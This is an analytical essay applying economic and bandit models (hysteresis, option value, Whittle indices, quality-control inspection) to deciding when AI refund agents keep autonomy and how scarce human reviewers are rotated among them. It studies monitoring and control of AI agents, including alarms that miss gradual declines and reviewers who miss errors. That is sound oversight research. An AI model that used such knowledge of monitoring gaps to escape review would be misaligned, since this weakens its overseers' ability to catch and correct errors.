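Delay can also do harm. Suppose customers dislike waiting for an employee to approve their refunds, and the shop loses another $1 in goodwill on each reviewed task. Review then costs $3 in all, so autonomy gains $2 a task in the good state and loses $2 in the bad state, and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. For an agent that blocks stolen cards or repairs security holes, waiting for approval might be more dangerous than acting without it.

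### When a false alarm is expensive

Withdrawing autonomy causes little disruption if reviewers are available, but much more if they have moved to other jobs, if the remaining staff have forgotten how to spot a bad refund, or if the shop's website now promises refunds within a minute. A sensitive alarm puts the shop through this disruption more often.

Suppose the refund agent does 10,000 tasks in the good state and then turns bad. The fast alarm withdraws autonomy when the chance of the bad state reaches 25%. It detects the decline after about 470 tasks, which cost the shop about $1,400. Before that, it goes off by mistake about 2.1 times. (This is slightly more than once in 5,000 tasks because the agent has not quite rebuilt its record when it gets its autonomy back.)

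The slow alarm is the CUSUM with a threshold of 10.8, which guarantees at most one false alarm per 50,000 tasks. A shop that planned with this guarantee would allow for 0.2 false alarms in 10,000 tasks. The standard formula gives a delay of nearly 2,700 tasks, which would cost about $8,000.

Each false alarm costs the shop $500 in lost savings if the agent then has to requalify over 500 reviewed tasks. The cost might be $5,000 if the shop also has to bring reviewers back from other work. The table leaves out the cost of switching after the real decline, which is the same for every alarm.

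| Alarm | False alarms | Cost of the delay | Total if a false alarm costs $500 | Total if a false alarm costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: chance of the bad state reaches 25% | 2.1 | $1,400 | $2,500 | $11,900 |
| Slow: CUSUM, threshold 10.8, planned from its guarantee | 0.2 | $8,000 | $8,100 | $9,000 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.3 | 0.2 | $2,900 | $3,000 | $3,900 |

When requalification is cheap, the fast alarm costs less than a third as much as the slow one. When switching is expensive, the slow alarm costs less. The two cost the same when a false alarm costs about $3,500. The slow alarm almost never goes off by mistake, which is less often than the guarantee implies, so its true cost is about $7,800 whether false alarms are cheap or expensive. Using this figure doesn't change which alarm costs less in either case.

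The CUSUM with the lower threshold is better than the slow alarm at either price, and better than the fast alarm once a false alarm costs more than about $800. A shop with expensive withdrawals should therefore choose a less sensitive alarm, but it doesn't have to accept a delay of 2,700 tasks.

The shop can also pay to keep the cost of withdrawal low. If employees continue to review a tenth of the refunds, they stay in practice at a net cost of 10 cents a task in the good state, or $1,000 over the ten weeks. If this cut the cost of a false alarm from $5,000 to $500, the fast alarm would cost about $3,500 in total, slightly less than the $3,900 for the best alarm without continued review. Leases make withdrawal automatic, so nobody has to argue for it, but they do not supply reviewers.

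### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Firms face a similar problem when they open and close factories. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms wait to invest until a product's price is well above its cost, and then stay in business through long periods of losses. This behavior looks irrational if a firm should operate whenever the price covers the cost.

Dixit had modelled this behaviour in 1989. A firm pays a one-off cost k to start production and another, l, to stop. While it operates, it earns a price P, which moves randomly over time, and pays a running cost w. If starting and stopping were free, the firm would operate whenever P was above w. By simple accounting, a firm with switching costs should enter when P covers both w and the interest on k, and leave when its losses exceed the interest on l.

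The best entry price is higher than simple accounting suggests, and the best exit price is lower. A firm that enters as soon as the price looks high enough may see it fall the next month, after paying the entry cost k. If the firm waits, it loses a month's profit but avoids an entry it would regret. An operating firm has a similar reason to tolerate losses for a while, since it would have to pay k again if it left and the price recovered. The range between the two thresholds is a band of inaction, in which an operating firm keeps operating and an idle one stays idle.

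Two conditions determine the thresholds. First, being active must be worth exactly k more than being idle at the entry price, and exactly l less at the exit price. Second, these two values must change with the price at the same rate at each threshold, because otherwise the firm could gain by moving the threshold slightly.

The refund agent's permissions can be treated the same way. Let its error rate drift at random, and let g be the shop's gain per task from autonomy, which is $2 minus $1,000 times the error rate. Let σ² be the variance that drift adds to g with each task, and let K be the cost of one withdrawal plus one later grant. Write D(g) for how much better off the shop is if the agent already has autonomy. Inside the band of inaction, and ignoring interest,

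(σ²/2) × D″(g) + g = 0.

The solution is a cubic curve. Requiring D to be flat at both thresholds, and to differ by K between them, puts the thresholds at +b and −b, where

b = (3σ²K/4)^(1/3).

In the earlier example of gradual drift, the error rate changed by about 0.05 percentage points over 1,000 tasks. That changes g by about 50 cents, so σ² is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025 per task.

| Cost of a withdrawal and a later grant | Grant autonomy when the error rate falls to | Withdraw it when the error rate rises to |
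|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.200% | 0.200% |
| $1 | 0.194% | 0.206% |
| $500 | 0.155% | 0.245% |
| $5,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Because b depends on a cube root, even a small cost opens a noticeable band, and a tenfold increase in cost only about doubles its width. How K is divided between granting and withdrawing makes no difference, since every grant is eventually followed by a withdrawal. If withdrawal becomes more expensive, the shop should therefore require a lower error rate before it grants autonomy and tolerate a higher one before it withdraws it. This model supports the advice to grant autonomy slowly but not the advice to withdraw it quickly.

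The figures are rough, especially in the last row. The formula allows the error rate to drift below zero, and it assumes that the shop can track the error rate closely, although the best estimate in that example had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. It also considers only the average cost in dollars, which would be a poor guide if a single error could ruin the company.

Hysteresis is hard to reconcile with a principle in Shajari's proposal, that current evidence should continuously justify an agent's authority. With a switching cost of $5,000, an agent that errs on 0.25% of its tasks should keep autonomy if it already has it, even though it loses the shop $500 a week and current evidence alone would not justify granting it autonomy. The shop can defend this decision only by including the switching cost, so somebody should check from time to time that the cost is real. Otherwise, the shop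 could always cite disruption as a reason not to withdraw autonomy.

Waiting is not the best policy in every model with switching costs. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm running a research project with unpredictable results. The firm should still wait until the project is past break-even before investing, but in some cases it should abandon the project while expected profits are still positive. An organisation might have a similar reason to withdraw autonomy early if it learns of unreviewed errors only months later. Review then provides information as well as preventing losses, so it is worth more than the losses it prevents.

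### The irreversibility effect

Harm may not be harder to reverse than delay. The shop may never recover a wrongly paid refund, but it also can't recover the $1,000 it spent on a week of needless review. The $1,000 per error already includes the cost of an unrecoverable refund. Irreversibility matters beyond that only when a decision removes a choice that the shop might want later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this for natural land, and Henry reached the same result independently in the same year. A later paper by one of them, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Somebody owns a tract of land and can develop it now or later, but can never undo the development. The benefits in the second period are uncertain until it begins.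 If the owner preserves the land now, the expected value of the second period is

E[max(preserve, develop)],

because the owner can choose after learning which is better. An analyst who ignores this learning would use

max(E[preserve], E[develop])

instead, as though the owner had to choose at once. The first expression can never be smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value of waiting. It does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher shows that this option value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment in the kind of model that Dixit used.

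In the earlier example of a permanent grant, the shop could expect to gain about $31,000 if it reviewed another 1,000 tasks before deciding, but only about $2,000 if it decided without that evidence. The option value is the difference, about $29,000.

Waiting has this value only if the shop learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about public projects, where delay gains nothing if further study cannot resolve the uncertainty. The shop would learn little about hard refunds from another month of reviewing easy ones. The result also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, and it can fail when the scale of the action is adjustable, as it would be if the shop could grant autonomy for a few tasks at a time.

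Irreversibility can also be a reason to act. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* confirms that sunk policy costs favour a later policy, while lasting damage favours an earlier one.

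The same conflict arises with agents. A company should be slow to grant autonomy if it can't rehire its reviewers after dismissing them, and slow to withdraw autonomy if that would mean dismantling an agent it couldn't afford to rebuild. A temporary return to review prevents further errors while leaving either decision open.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply these ideas to the adoption of AI across a whole economy. They imagine a new technology that can replace an old one in every sector. Its output grows faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became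 clear that they harmed learning.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it.

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at some point, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes future damage and the output the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls, and adoption spreads from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous.

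In the numerical example, μ, the probability that the technology will cause a disaster, starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce μ to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

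A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. Potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, where a short delay at the start hardly affects them. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

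The decades in this example are not a forecast. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from early adoption in any case. More importantly, if η is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and a sector should adopt as soon as the technology is better. The reason for delay in the model is the chance of getting stuck with the technology, which doesn't apply to an organisation that would notice trouble immediately and could always switch back.

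Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated firms adopt new technology too fast when other people bear part of the damage. The refund shop loses money when its agent grants refunds it should have refused, but customers lose money when the agent wrongly rejects their claims. If the shop leaves customers' losses out of its $1,000 per error, its threshold will be too lenient from their point of view.

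### Gans's case for learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm can be discovered only through use. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which it has been adopted. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and also damage d if the technology is harmful.

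The refund agent fits this model if b is $1 and d is $4, since autonomy then gains $1 a task in the good state and loses $3 in the bad state. Suppose the two periods are equally important and the shop can withdraw autonomy after the first. Let q be the chance of the bad state. If the shop grants full autonomy, it expects to earn $1 − $4q a task in the first period. It then knows the agent's state, so in the second period it earns $1 if the agent is good and returns to review if it is bad. The total is

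($1 − $4q) + (1 − q) × $1 = $2 − $5q,

which is positive as long as q is below 40%. Without learning, the limit was 25%. The shop should accept an expected loss at first because the experience will improve its later decision. (In Gans's general formula for this limit, the January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator where the payoffs give a plus.)

If the grant is irreversible, learning by use makes a hopeful shop more cautious and a doubtful one more willing to try the agent. With the same payoffs, the shop should grant autonomy over all tasks in the first period only if q is below about 14%. If q is 25%, it should grant autonomy over half of them. It should still try the agent on some tasks until q reaches about 29%, whereas without learning it would stop at 25%.

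Gans compares four cases with a planner who cannot learn at all. "Optimistic" means that adoption looks worthwhile on present beliefs.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory, without use | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Gans accepts their precautionary argument when adoption is irreversible.

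The refund shop, however, learns just as much while it reviews every refund, provided that the agent and the customers behave the same way with and without review. Gans's argument for moving faster then no longer applies, and the threshold returns to 25%. The argument does apply when review hides the problem. For example, fraudsters may not look for weaknesses until they discover that nobody is checking, and a long trial under review would never expose that risk.

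Gans suggests that laboratory tests can show a technology's direct effects but may miss what happens once people adapt to it. Investing in limiting harm can also reduce the need to learn by using the technology. If the shop capped each unreviewed refund at $50, it would lose less in the bad state, so it would have less to gain from finding out quickly which state the agent was in.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a setting where information can come from expanding a technology or from letting time pass. A regulator oversees a firm that may know more than the regulator and that bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as the regulator learns.

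The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If a firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, it expects to learn something worth waiting for, and its caution also benefits the regulator. This arrangement would suit a company in which a product team wants more autonomy for its agent and a risk team has to approve it. However, the model assumes that expansion is irreversible, so it can guide decisions about granting autonomy but not about withdrawing it.

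### The TRAP simulation

Rules with two speeds can also go wrong through their design. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated one called TRAP, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. It combines three readings, each between 0 and 1, into a score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

The score corresponds to one of six authority levels, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80.

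1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous reading, cut the agent's authority at once to the level that the new score supports, unless it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, count one good reading. After three in a row, raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, leave the level alone and reset the count.

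Shihab and colleagues compared this with a symmetric rule that needs three consecutive readings to move in either direction. They ran both rules on the same 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long. In every history, the agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They mainly measured excess authority, the number of those 20 intervals in which the agent held a higher level than its score supported.

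When the decline was abrupt, TRAP cut authority in the same interval, as its designers intended. Agents held excess authority for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. TRAP also began to restore authority sooner, 10.7 intervals after recovery began instead of 17.1. It was faster partly because it was less cautious. About 56% of its increases after recovery began came while the trust reading was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule.

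In a further experiment, the researchers spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals.

| Length of the decline | Excess authority under TRAP, of 20 intervals | Under the symmetric rule | With a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

After a gradual decline, TRAP was about as useful as having no rule. It cut authority in 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 intervals, and in none when it took 10 or 20. The figures are lower for longer declines because the score takes longer to drop below the agent's level, which leaves fewer intervals in which excess authority is possible.

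Step 1 causes this because it depends only on how fast the score falls, not on how low it is. A total fall of about 0.31 covers roughly two authority levels. If it happens in ten steps of 0.03, no single step exceeds 0.10, and the agent keeps its level however far the score falls. The symmetric rule compares the score with the bottom of the agent's current level, so it eventually responds to any deep enough decline.

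A refund shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it withdraws autonomy only if the agent's error rate rises by more than 0.1 percentage points in a week. A climb from 0.1% to 0.5% over ten weeks is 0.04 points a week, so it would never trigger the rule. By the end of the climb, the shop would have lost about $11,000 since the rate passed break-even, and it would keep losing $3,000 a week. CUSUM avoids this because it adds up evidence from many weeks.

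Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a second trigger that would cut authority whenever the score is too low for the agent's level, no matter how slowly the score fell. This would almost certainly shorten the periods of excess authority, since the symmetric rule already does so with a similar trigger, but the number of extra false alarms would depend on how noisy the score is.

In the simulation, agents in identical condition could also hold different levels. In ordinary runs, about half of the conditions that occurred more than once did so at two or more levels. In a test with constructed histories, two agents both had a score of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3. If their scores stayed there, the lower agent would climb only to level 2, because it would need 0.55 to go further, while the other would stay at level 3.

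Hysteresis is meant to make decisions depend partly on history. In Dixit's model, however, the cost of switching determines how wide the band should be, and TRAP includes no such cost. TRAP also uses a 0.05 margin and three readings that were not fitted to data. If a customer or manager asked why two equally good agents had different permissions, a company using the rule could only answer that one of them had once performed badly.

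In these simulations, a random number generator produced the readings of trust, stability and risk, no AI agent took part, and the authority levels carried no actual permissions. All 100 traces came from a single configuration, so the small differences between the rules might not hold elsewhere. Excess authority is also measured against TRAP's own score, which may be a poor guide to the harm an agent would do. The failure after gradual declines is more certain than the other results, because a rule that lowers authority only after a sharp drop will miss any decline made of small steps, whatever the score measures.

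## Deciding which agents to keep checking: restless bandits

So far the shop has had one refund agent and as many reviewers as it wanted. Suppose it now runs ten refund agents, each doing 1,000 tasks a week, and has only two reviewers. Each reviewer can check all of one agent's work, so the other eight agents act alone that week. The shop can no longer always return an agent to review when its chance of being in the bad state reaches 25%, because five agents may reach 25% at once. It has to decide which agents need review most.

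### Bandit problems and the Gittins index

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can play one at a time. Each play earns money and reveals something about that machine, so the gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that looks best and others that might turn out better. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces the problem to Thompson, who wanted to divide patients between two treatments so that fewer received the worse one.

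The number of situations to plan for grows exponentially with the number of machines, and for a long time the problem seemed intractable. Then Gittins and Jones showed that the gambler can score each machine separately and always play the one with the highest score. This score, the Gittins index, is the best average reward that the machine can offer if the gambler may stop playing it at any time:

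index = the highest possible value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted reward) / (expected discounted playing time).

Discounting means that later rewards count for less. Suppose an unfamiliar agent is equally likely to earn the shop $1,000 a week or lose it $3,000 a week, the first week shows which, and each week of delay takes 2% off the value of a payment. The shop would drop a bad agent after one week and keep a good one for good, and all the later weeks together are worth 49 weeks now. The index is

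(−$1,000 + 0.5 × 49 × $1,000) / (1 + 0.5 × 49) ≈ $920 a week.

So the shop should prefer this agent to one that is certain to earn $900 a week, even though it expects this agent to lose $1,000 in the first week.

Gittins and Jones assumed that a machine changes only when somebody plays it. This assumption fails for AI agents, because a provider can update a model whether or not anyone is checking its work. In 1988, Whittle extended the problem to machines that keep changing while left alone, which he called restless.

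### When an unchecked grant expires

Take an agent that the shop knows to be good and now leaves alone, without hearing how its refunds turn out. If it has a chance h of turning bad before each task, the chance that it is bad after t tasks is

q = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

*Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks* (Liu and Zhao, 2011) applies the same formula to parts of a computer network that an attacker may have broken into since the last inspection. With h at 1 in 10,000, as before, q reaches 25% when 0.9999^t = 0.75, which gives t ≈ 2,900, or just under three weeks. After that, the shop can no longer justify leaving the agent unreviewed, even though it knows of nothing that has gone wrong.

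The date depends almost entirely on the rate of change. At the rate of undisclosed model changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, the grant would last about 17 weeks, even if every change turned the agent bad.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) estimates how quickly evidence goes out of date for a deployed agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Trainers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between logged updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change seen around any update. The five-week estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps.

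Zhang and Esposito also work out how often to evaluate such an agent. When each evaluation is fairly precise, the best interval is

√(2 × cost of an evaluation / (cost of uncertainty × drift rate)),

where the drift rate is the variance that drift adds each week. An agent that drifts four times as fast therefore needs evaluation twice as often. They add that evaluation has no value if the firm would do the same thing whatever it found.

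### Whittle's index

Whittle's solution was to imagine a subsidy for leaving an option alone. Suppose somebody paid the shop for each week it did not review a particular agent. If the shop had doubts about the agent, it would still review it when the subsidy was small, but not when it was large. The agent's Whittle index is the subsidy at which the shop is indifferent between reviewing the agent and leaving it alone. Glazebrook et al., in *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems*, point out that one can also read the index as a charge for service, which here is the most the shop would pay for a week of review. The shop calculates the index for each agent and reviews the two with the highest.

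The index comes from relaxing the limit on reviewers. The shop no longer has to review exactly two agents every week, only two a week on average, and it pays a fixed price for each review. At the right price, it chooses to buy two reviews a week on average. Only the price now links the decisions about different agents, so the shop can solve ten small problems, one per agent, instead of one huge one.

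This works only if each option is indexable, meaning that as the subsidy rises, the set of conditions in which it is best to leave the option alone grows from none to all without ever shrinking. If a higher subsidy could make the shop start reviewing an agent it would have left alone at a lower one, no single number would describe how much the agent needed review. Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability, and researchers usually have to prove it for each model separately.

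Even with indexable options, the rule is not always the best one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1999 that restless bandit problems are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost certainly, then, no fast method solves every case exactly. Niño-Mora notes that this hardness result holds even if the options change in a completely predictable way.

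The index rule does well when there are many options. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as the number of options grows and the fraction that can receive attention stays fixed, the best possible reward per option approaches that of the relaxed problem. Under certain conditions, the index rule's reward per option does too. This result gives little assurance about how well the rule works with only ten agents.

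Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, studied radio channels that, like the refund agents, have only two states. The channels switch at random between good and bad. Liu and Zhao proved that they are indexable and found an explicit formula for the index. In a simulation with seven unequal channels, the index rule came close to the best possible performance, while always picking the channel with the highest immediate reward did much worse.

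### Ten agents and two reviewers

The network model in Liu and Zhao's 2011 paper is closest to the shop's problem because its aim is to find faulty parts and repair them. Suppose a week of review prevents every serious error, shows what state the agent is in, and lets the shop repair a bad agent at no extra cost. A reviewed agent then starts the next week in the good state.

Let E₁ be the loss the shop expects in the first week without review, E₂ the loss in the second, and so on. If a review costs λ and the shop reviews an agent after every n unreviewed weeks, its average weekly cost is

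(E₁ + … + Eₙ + λ) / (n + 1).

The index is the λ at which the shop is indifferent between reviewing now and waiting another week. Setting the costs for n and n + 1 equal gives

index after n unreviewed weeks = (n + 1) × Eₙ₊₁ − (E₁ + … + Eₙ).

| Unreviewed weeks so far | Chance that the agent is bad | Expected loss in another unreviewed week | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1,190 | $1,190 |
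| 1 | 10% | $1,560 | $1,920 |
| 2 | 18% | $1,880 | $2,900 |
| 3 | 26% | $2,180 | $4,090 |
| 4 | 33% | $2,450 | $5,430 |

The index is higher than the next week's loss because a review also ends the losses of an agent that has turned bad.

Because all ten agents have the same costs and the same chance of turning bad, the agent with the highest index is always the one that has gone longest without review. Liu and Zhao proved that this rotation is the best possible policy for identical components, and the shop can follow it without knowing the drift rate or the cost of an error. Each agent is reviewed one week in five. By the end of its four unreviewed weeks, the chance that it is bad is 33%, so two reviewers cannot keep that chance below 25% for every agent.

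The index can also be used to decide how many reviewers to hire. A week of review costs $2,000, and an agent's index passes that figure after two unreviewed weeks. If the shop could hire as many reviewers as it wanted at that price, it would therefore review each agent every third week. This is slightly sooner than the 2,900-task expiry date, which ignores the value of repairs. With two reviewers, unreviewed errors cost about $13,600 a week across the ten agents. A third reviewer would reduce this by about $3,500 and a fourth by another $2,250, both more than the $2,000 wage. A fifth would save only $1,920, so the shop should hire four.

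The index is more useful when the agents differ. Suppose one agent turns bad after one week on average instead of ten, and the shop hasn't reviewed it or an ordinary agent for seven weeks. The fast-changing agent is almost certainly bad, while the ordinary one has about a 50% chance of being good. Yet the ordinary agent has the higher index, about $10,000 compared with $9,000, because a repair keeps it good for ten weeks on average and keeps the fast-changing agent good for only one. If the shop always reviewed the agent it doubted most, it would use its reviewers' time on repairs that don't last. An agent that changes this fast probably shouldn't handle refunds at all.

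Instead of reviewing all or none of an agent's work, the two reviewers could check a random fifth of every agent's refunds. After a long clean run, the chance that an agent was bad would level off at about 12%. A single serious error would raise it to 42% and send the agent to full review. A bad agent would make such an error in the sample after about 1,000 tasks on average, whereas under the rotation its next review would not start for about 2,000 tasks. But the good agents would cause about two false alarms a week. Clearing each alarm would take at least 200 clean tasks under full review, so false alarms would take about a fifth of the reviewers' time. On these figures, sampling still looks somewhat better than rotation, as long as the shop can move reviewers quickly to a suspect agent.

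### Reviewers' attention

These calculations assume that a reviewer can do a fixed amount of checking each week and misses no errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. In its model, reviewers tire, and beyond some point, referring more actions makes the system less safe. The study did not test real reviewers, but the arithmetic is plausible. If a refund reviewer takes on two agents instead of one and catches half as large a share of the errors, the shop prevents no more errors than before and has weaker evidence about both agents.

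People may not notice when their checking fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. When *READY or Not* assumed that reviewers resolve 80% of cases correctly, 311 of 496 policies could qualify only by sending every case to review.

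Some reviewers are also stricter than others. Two of the trainers who scored micro1's interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they rated the same batches. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores levelled off even though the agent was improving. A shop that rotates reviewers among ten agents could mistake a reviewer's strictness for poor work by the agent and withdraw its autonomy. Having two reviewers check some of the same refunds would show how much their strictness differs.

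*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking, among other things, how many planted errors they catch. If a reviewer's load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Whittle's index can help with this choice. If another week of review costs $2,000 and its best use is worth $4,090, the shop should hire another reviewer. If it can't, it should pause an agent when the expected loss from another unreviewed week is greater than the cost of making customers wait.

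### What review and autonomy each reveal

In most bandit problems, people learn about a risky option by taking the risk. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only by lending the money. With the refund agents, review is the safe option, and people usually learn more from it. Review reveals every error if the reviewers are good, while autonomy reveals only the errors that come to light by themselves.

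Learning theorists call a closely related problem apple tasting. Somebody sorting apples finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it, so the feedback is one-sided. A sorter who stops tasting as soon as the apples seem good will not notice when a bad batch arrives, so some tasting always has to continue.

How much review has to continue depends on how many errors surface without it. Suppose the shop reviews no work but promptly learns of about half of all serious errors. As long as it learns of none, the chance that the agent is bad levels off at about 5%, and the grant never expires. If the shop would learn of only about a tenth of the errors, the chance levels off at 25%, just as it did when the shop reviewed a random tenth of the work. If it would learn of fewer than that, hearing of no errors is too weak as evidence to keep the grant from eventually running out.

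Customers also complain about only some of an agent's mistakes. A customer whose valid claim the agent rejected will probably complain, but one who got an undeserved refund has no reason to. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. They took this as a sign that the agent was improving, but not as a measure of how much, because users' willingness to complain can change.

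Some behaviour appears only when the agent acts without prior approval. Some fraudsters, for example, wait until nobody is checking. The shop could still observe this behaviour by letting the agent pay refunds on its own and checking a random sample the next day, though these checks would come too late to prevent errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar audit, in which people review a sample of the cases that the automatic monitor did not flag, to estimate how many errors it misses.

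### Inspection, repair and Ross's four regions

Feedback can be one-sided in factories too. In *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, Ross (1968) considers a machine that can go bad without its owner knowing. In each period, the owner can produce an item without inspecting it, produce and inspect, or stop and repair the machine. The owner doesn't learn of losses on uninspected items, so only inspection reveals the machine's state.

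Ross shows that the best policy can divide the owner's level of doubt about the machine into four regions. Girshick and Rubin, whose control rule came up earlier, had stated that three are always enough, with the owner producing unchecked when doubt is low, inspecting when it is moderate and repairing when it is high. Ross credits Taylor with the first counterexample. In one example, the machine has a 10% chance of turning bad in each period, production by a bad machine costs 4 per period, inspection costs 6 and repair costs 10. With eight periods to go, the best policy is as follows.

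| Chance that the machine is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 40.4% | Produce without inspection |
| 40.4% to 48.9% | Inspect |
| 48.9% to 52.1% | Produce without inspection |
| Above 52.1% | Repair |

In the third range, one more period of production raises the doubt enough that the owner will repair the machine next time anyway, so paying 6 to find out its state first is not worth it.

For an AI agent, repair might mean restoring the previous version of the model or prompt. If this costs little more than an investigation, Ross's results imply that the shop should sometimes restore the old version without investigating, once a fault seems likely enough. That assumes the old version was good and that the fault lies in the agent, not in a new kind of customer request.

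*A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* extends Ross's model to imperfect observations during both production and inspection. The extended model is closer to a shop with tired reviewers and occasional complaints.

### Retesting an agent that has lost its autonomy

If an agent returns to full review after a withdrawal, every refund it handles is a new test, so the shop will soon notice if it improves. But if reviewers are scarce and the shop switches the agent off, the agent produces no new evidence, and the supplier may fix it without the shop finding out.

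Research on bandits with unknown, changing rewards deals with this problem. It measures a method by its regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the option that was best at the time. When rewards never change and the options are clearly different, good methods have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proved that with even two changes at unknown times, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

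Methods that work best in a stable world do especially badly when the options change. They try inferior-looking options less and less often, so they can take a very long time to notice that one has improved. Garivier and Moulines showed that for a standard method of this type, regret can be as large as a constant times T/log T, where T is the number of rounds. That is almost proportional to T. In one of their simulations, the best of three options lost its lead for 2,000 rounds and then regained it. The standard method switched away quickly but took very long to switch back. Two methods that discounted or ignored old results wasted much less time.

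Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow any mixture of gradual and sudden changes, as long as they add up to no more than a total V. With K options, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

One method that comes close to this discards everything it has learned at regular intervals and starts again. The best interval is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), so if rewards change eight times as fast, the method should restart four times as often. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) finds that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting can all reach the best possible order of regret. For a seller setting prices, Keskin and Zeevi (2015) discount old data when demand shifts smoothly and test repeatedly for a change when demand shifts in bursts.

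If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. This is the realistic case for AI agents, which can drift for as long as they are in service. The shop should therefore not expect its mistakes to disappear as it gains experience, and it should keep retesting any agent it might want to use again.

The bounds give orders of magnitude, not schedules. For the refund agent, a schedule follows from the costs. Suppose the shop has switched off a bad agent, and each week in which it stays off after a fix costs $1,000 in lost savings. Testing it on 1,000 old refunds with known answers costs $500, and each week there is a 10% chance that the supplier fixes it without telling anyone. If the shop tests every m weeks, it needs about 1/(0.1 × m) tests before the fix and then loses about m/2 weeks of savings. The total is smallest at

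m = √(2 × $500 / (0.1 × $1,000)) ≈ 3.2 weeks.

If fixes happen a quarter as often, the best interval doubles to about six weeks. The shop should also run the test whenever the supplier announces a new version.

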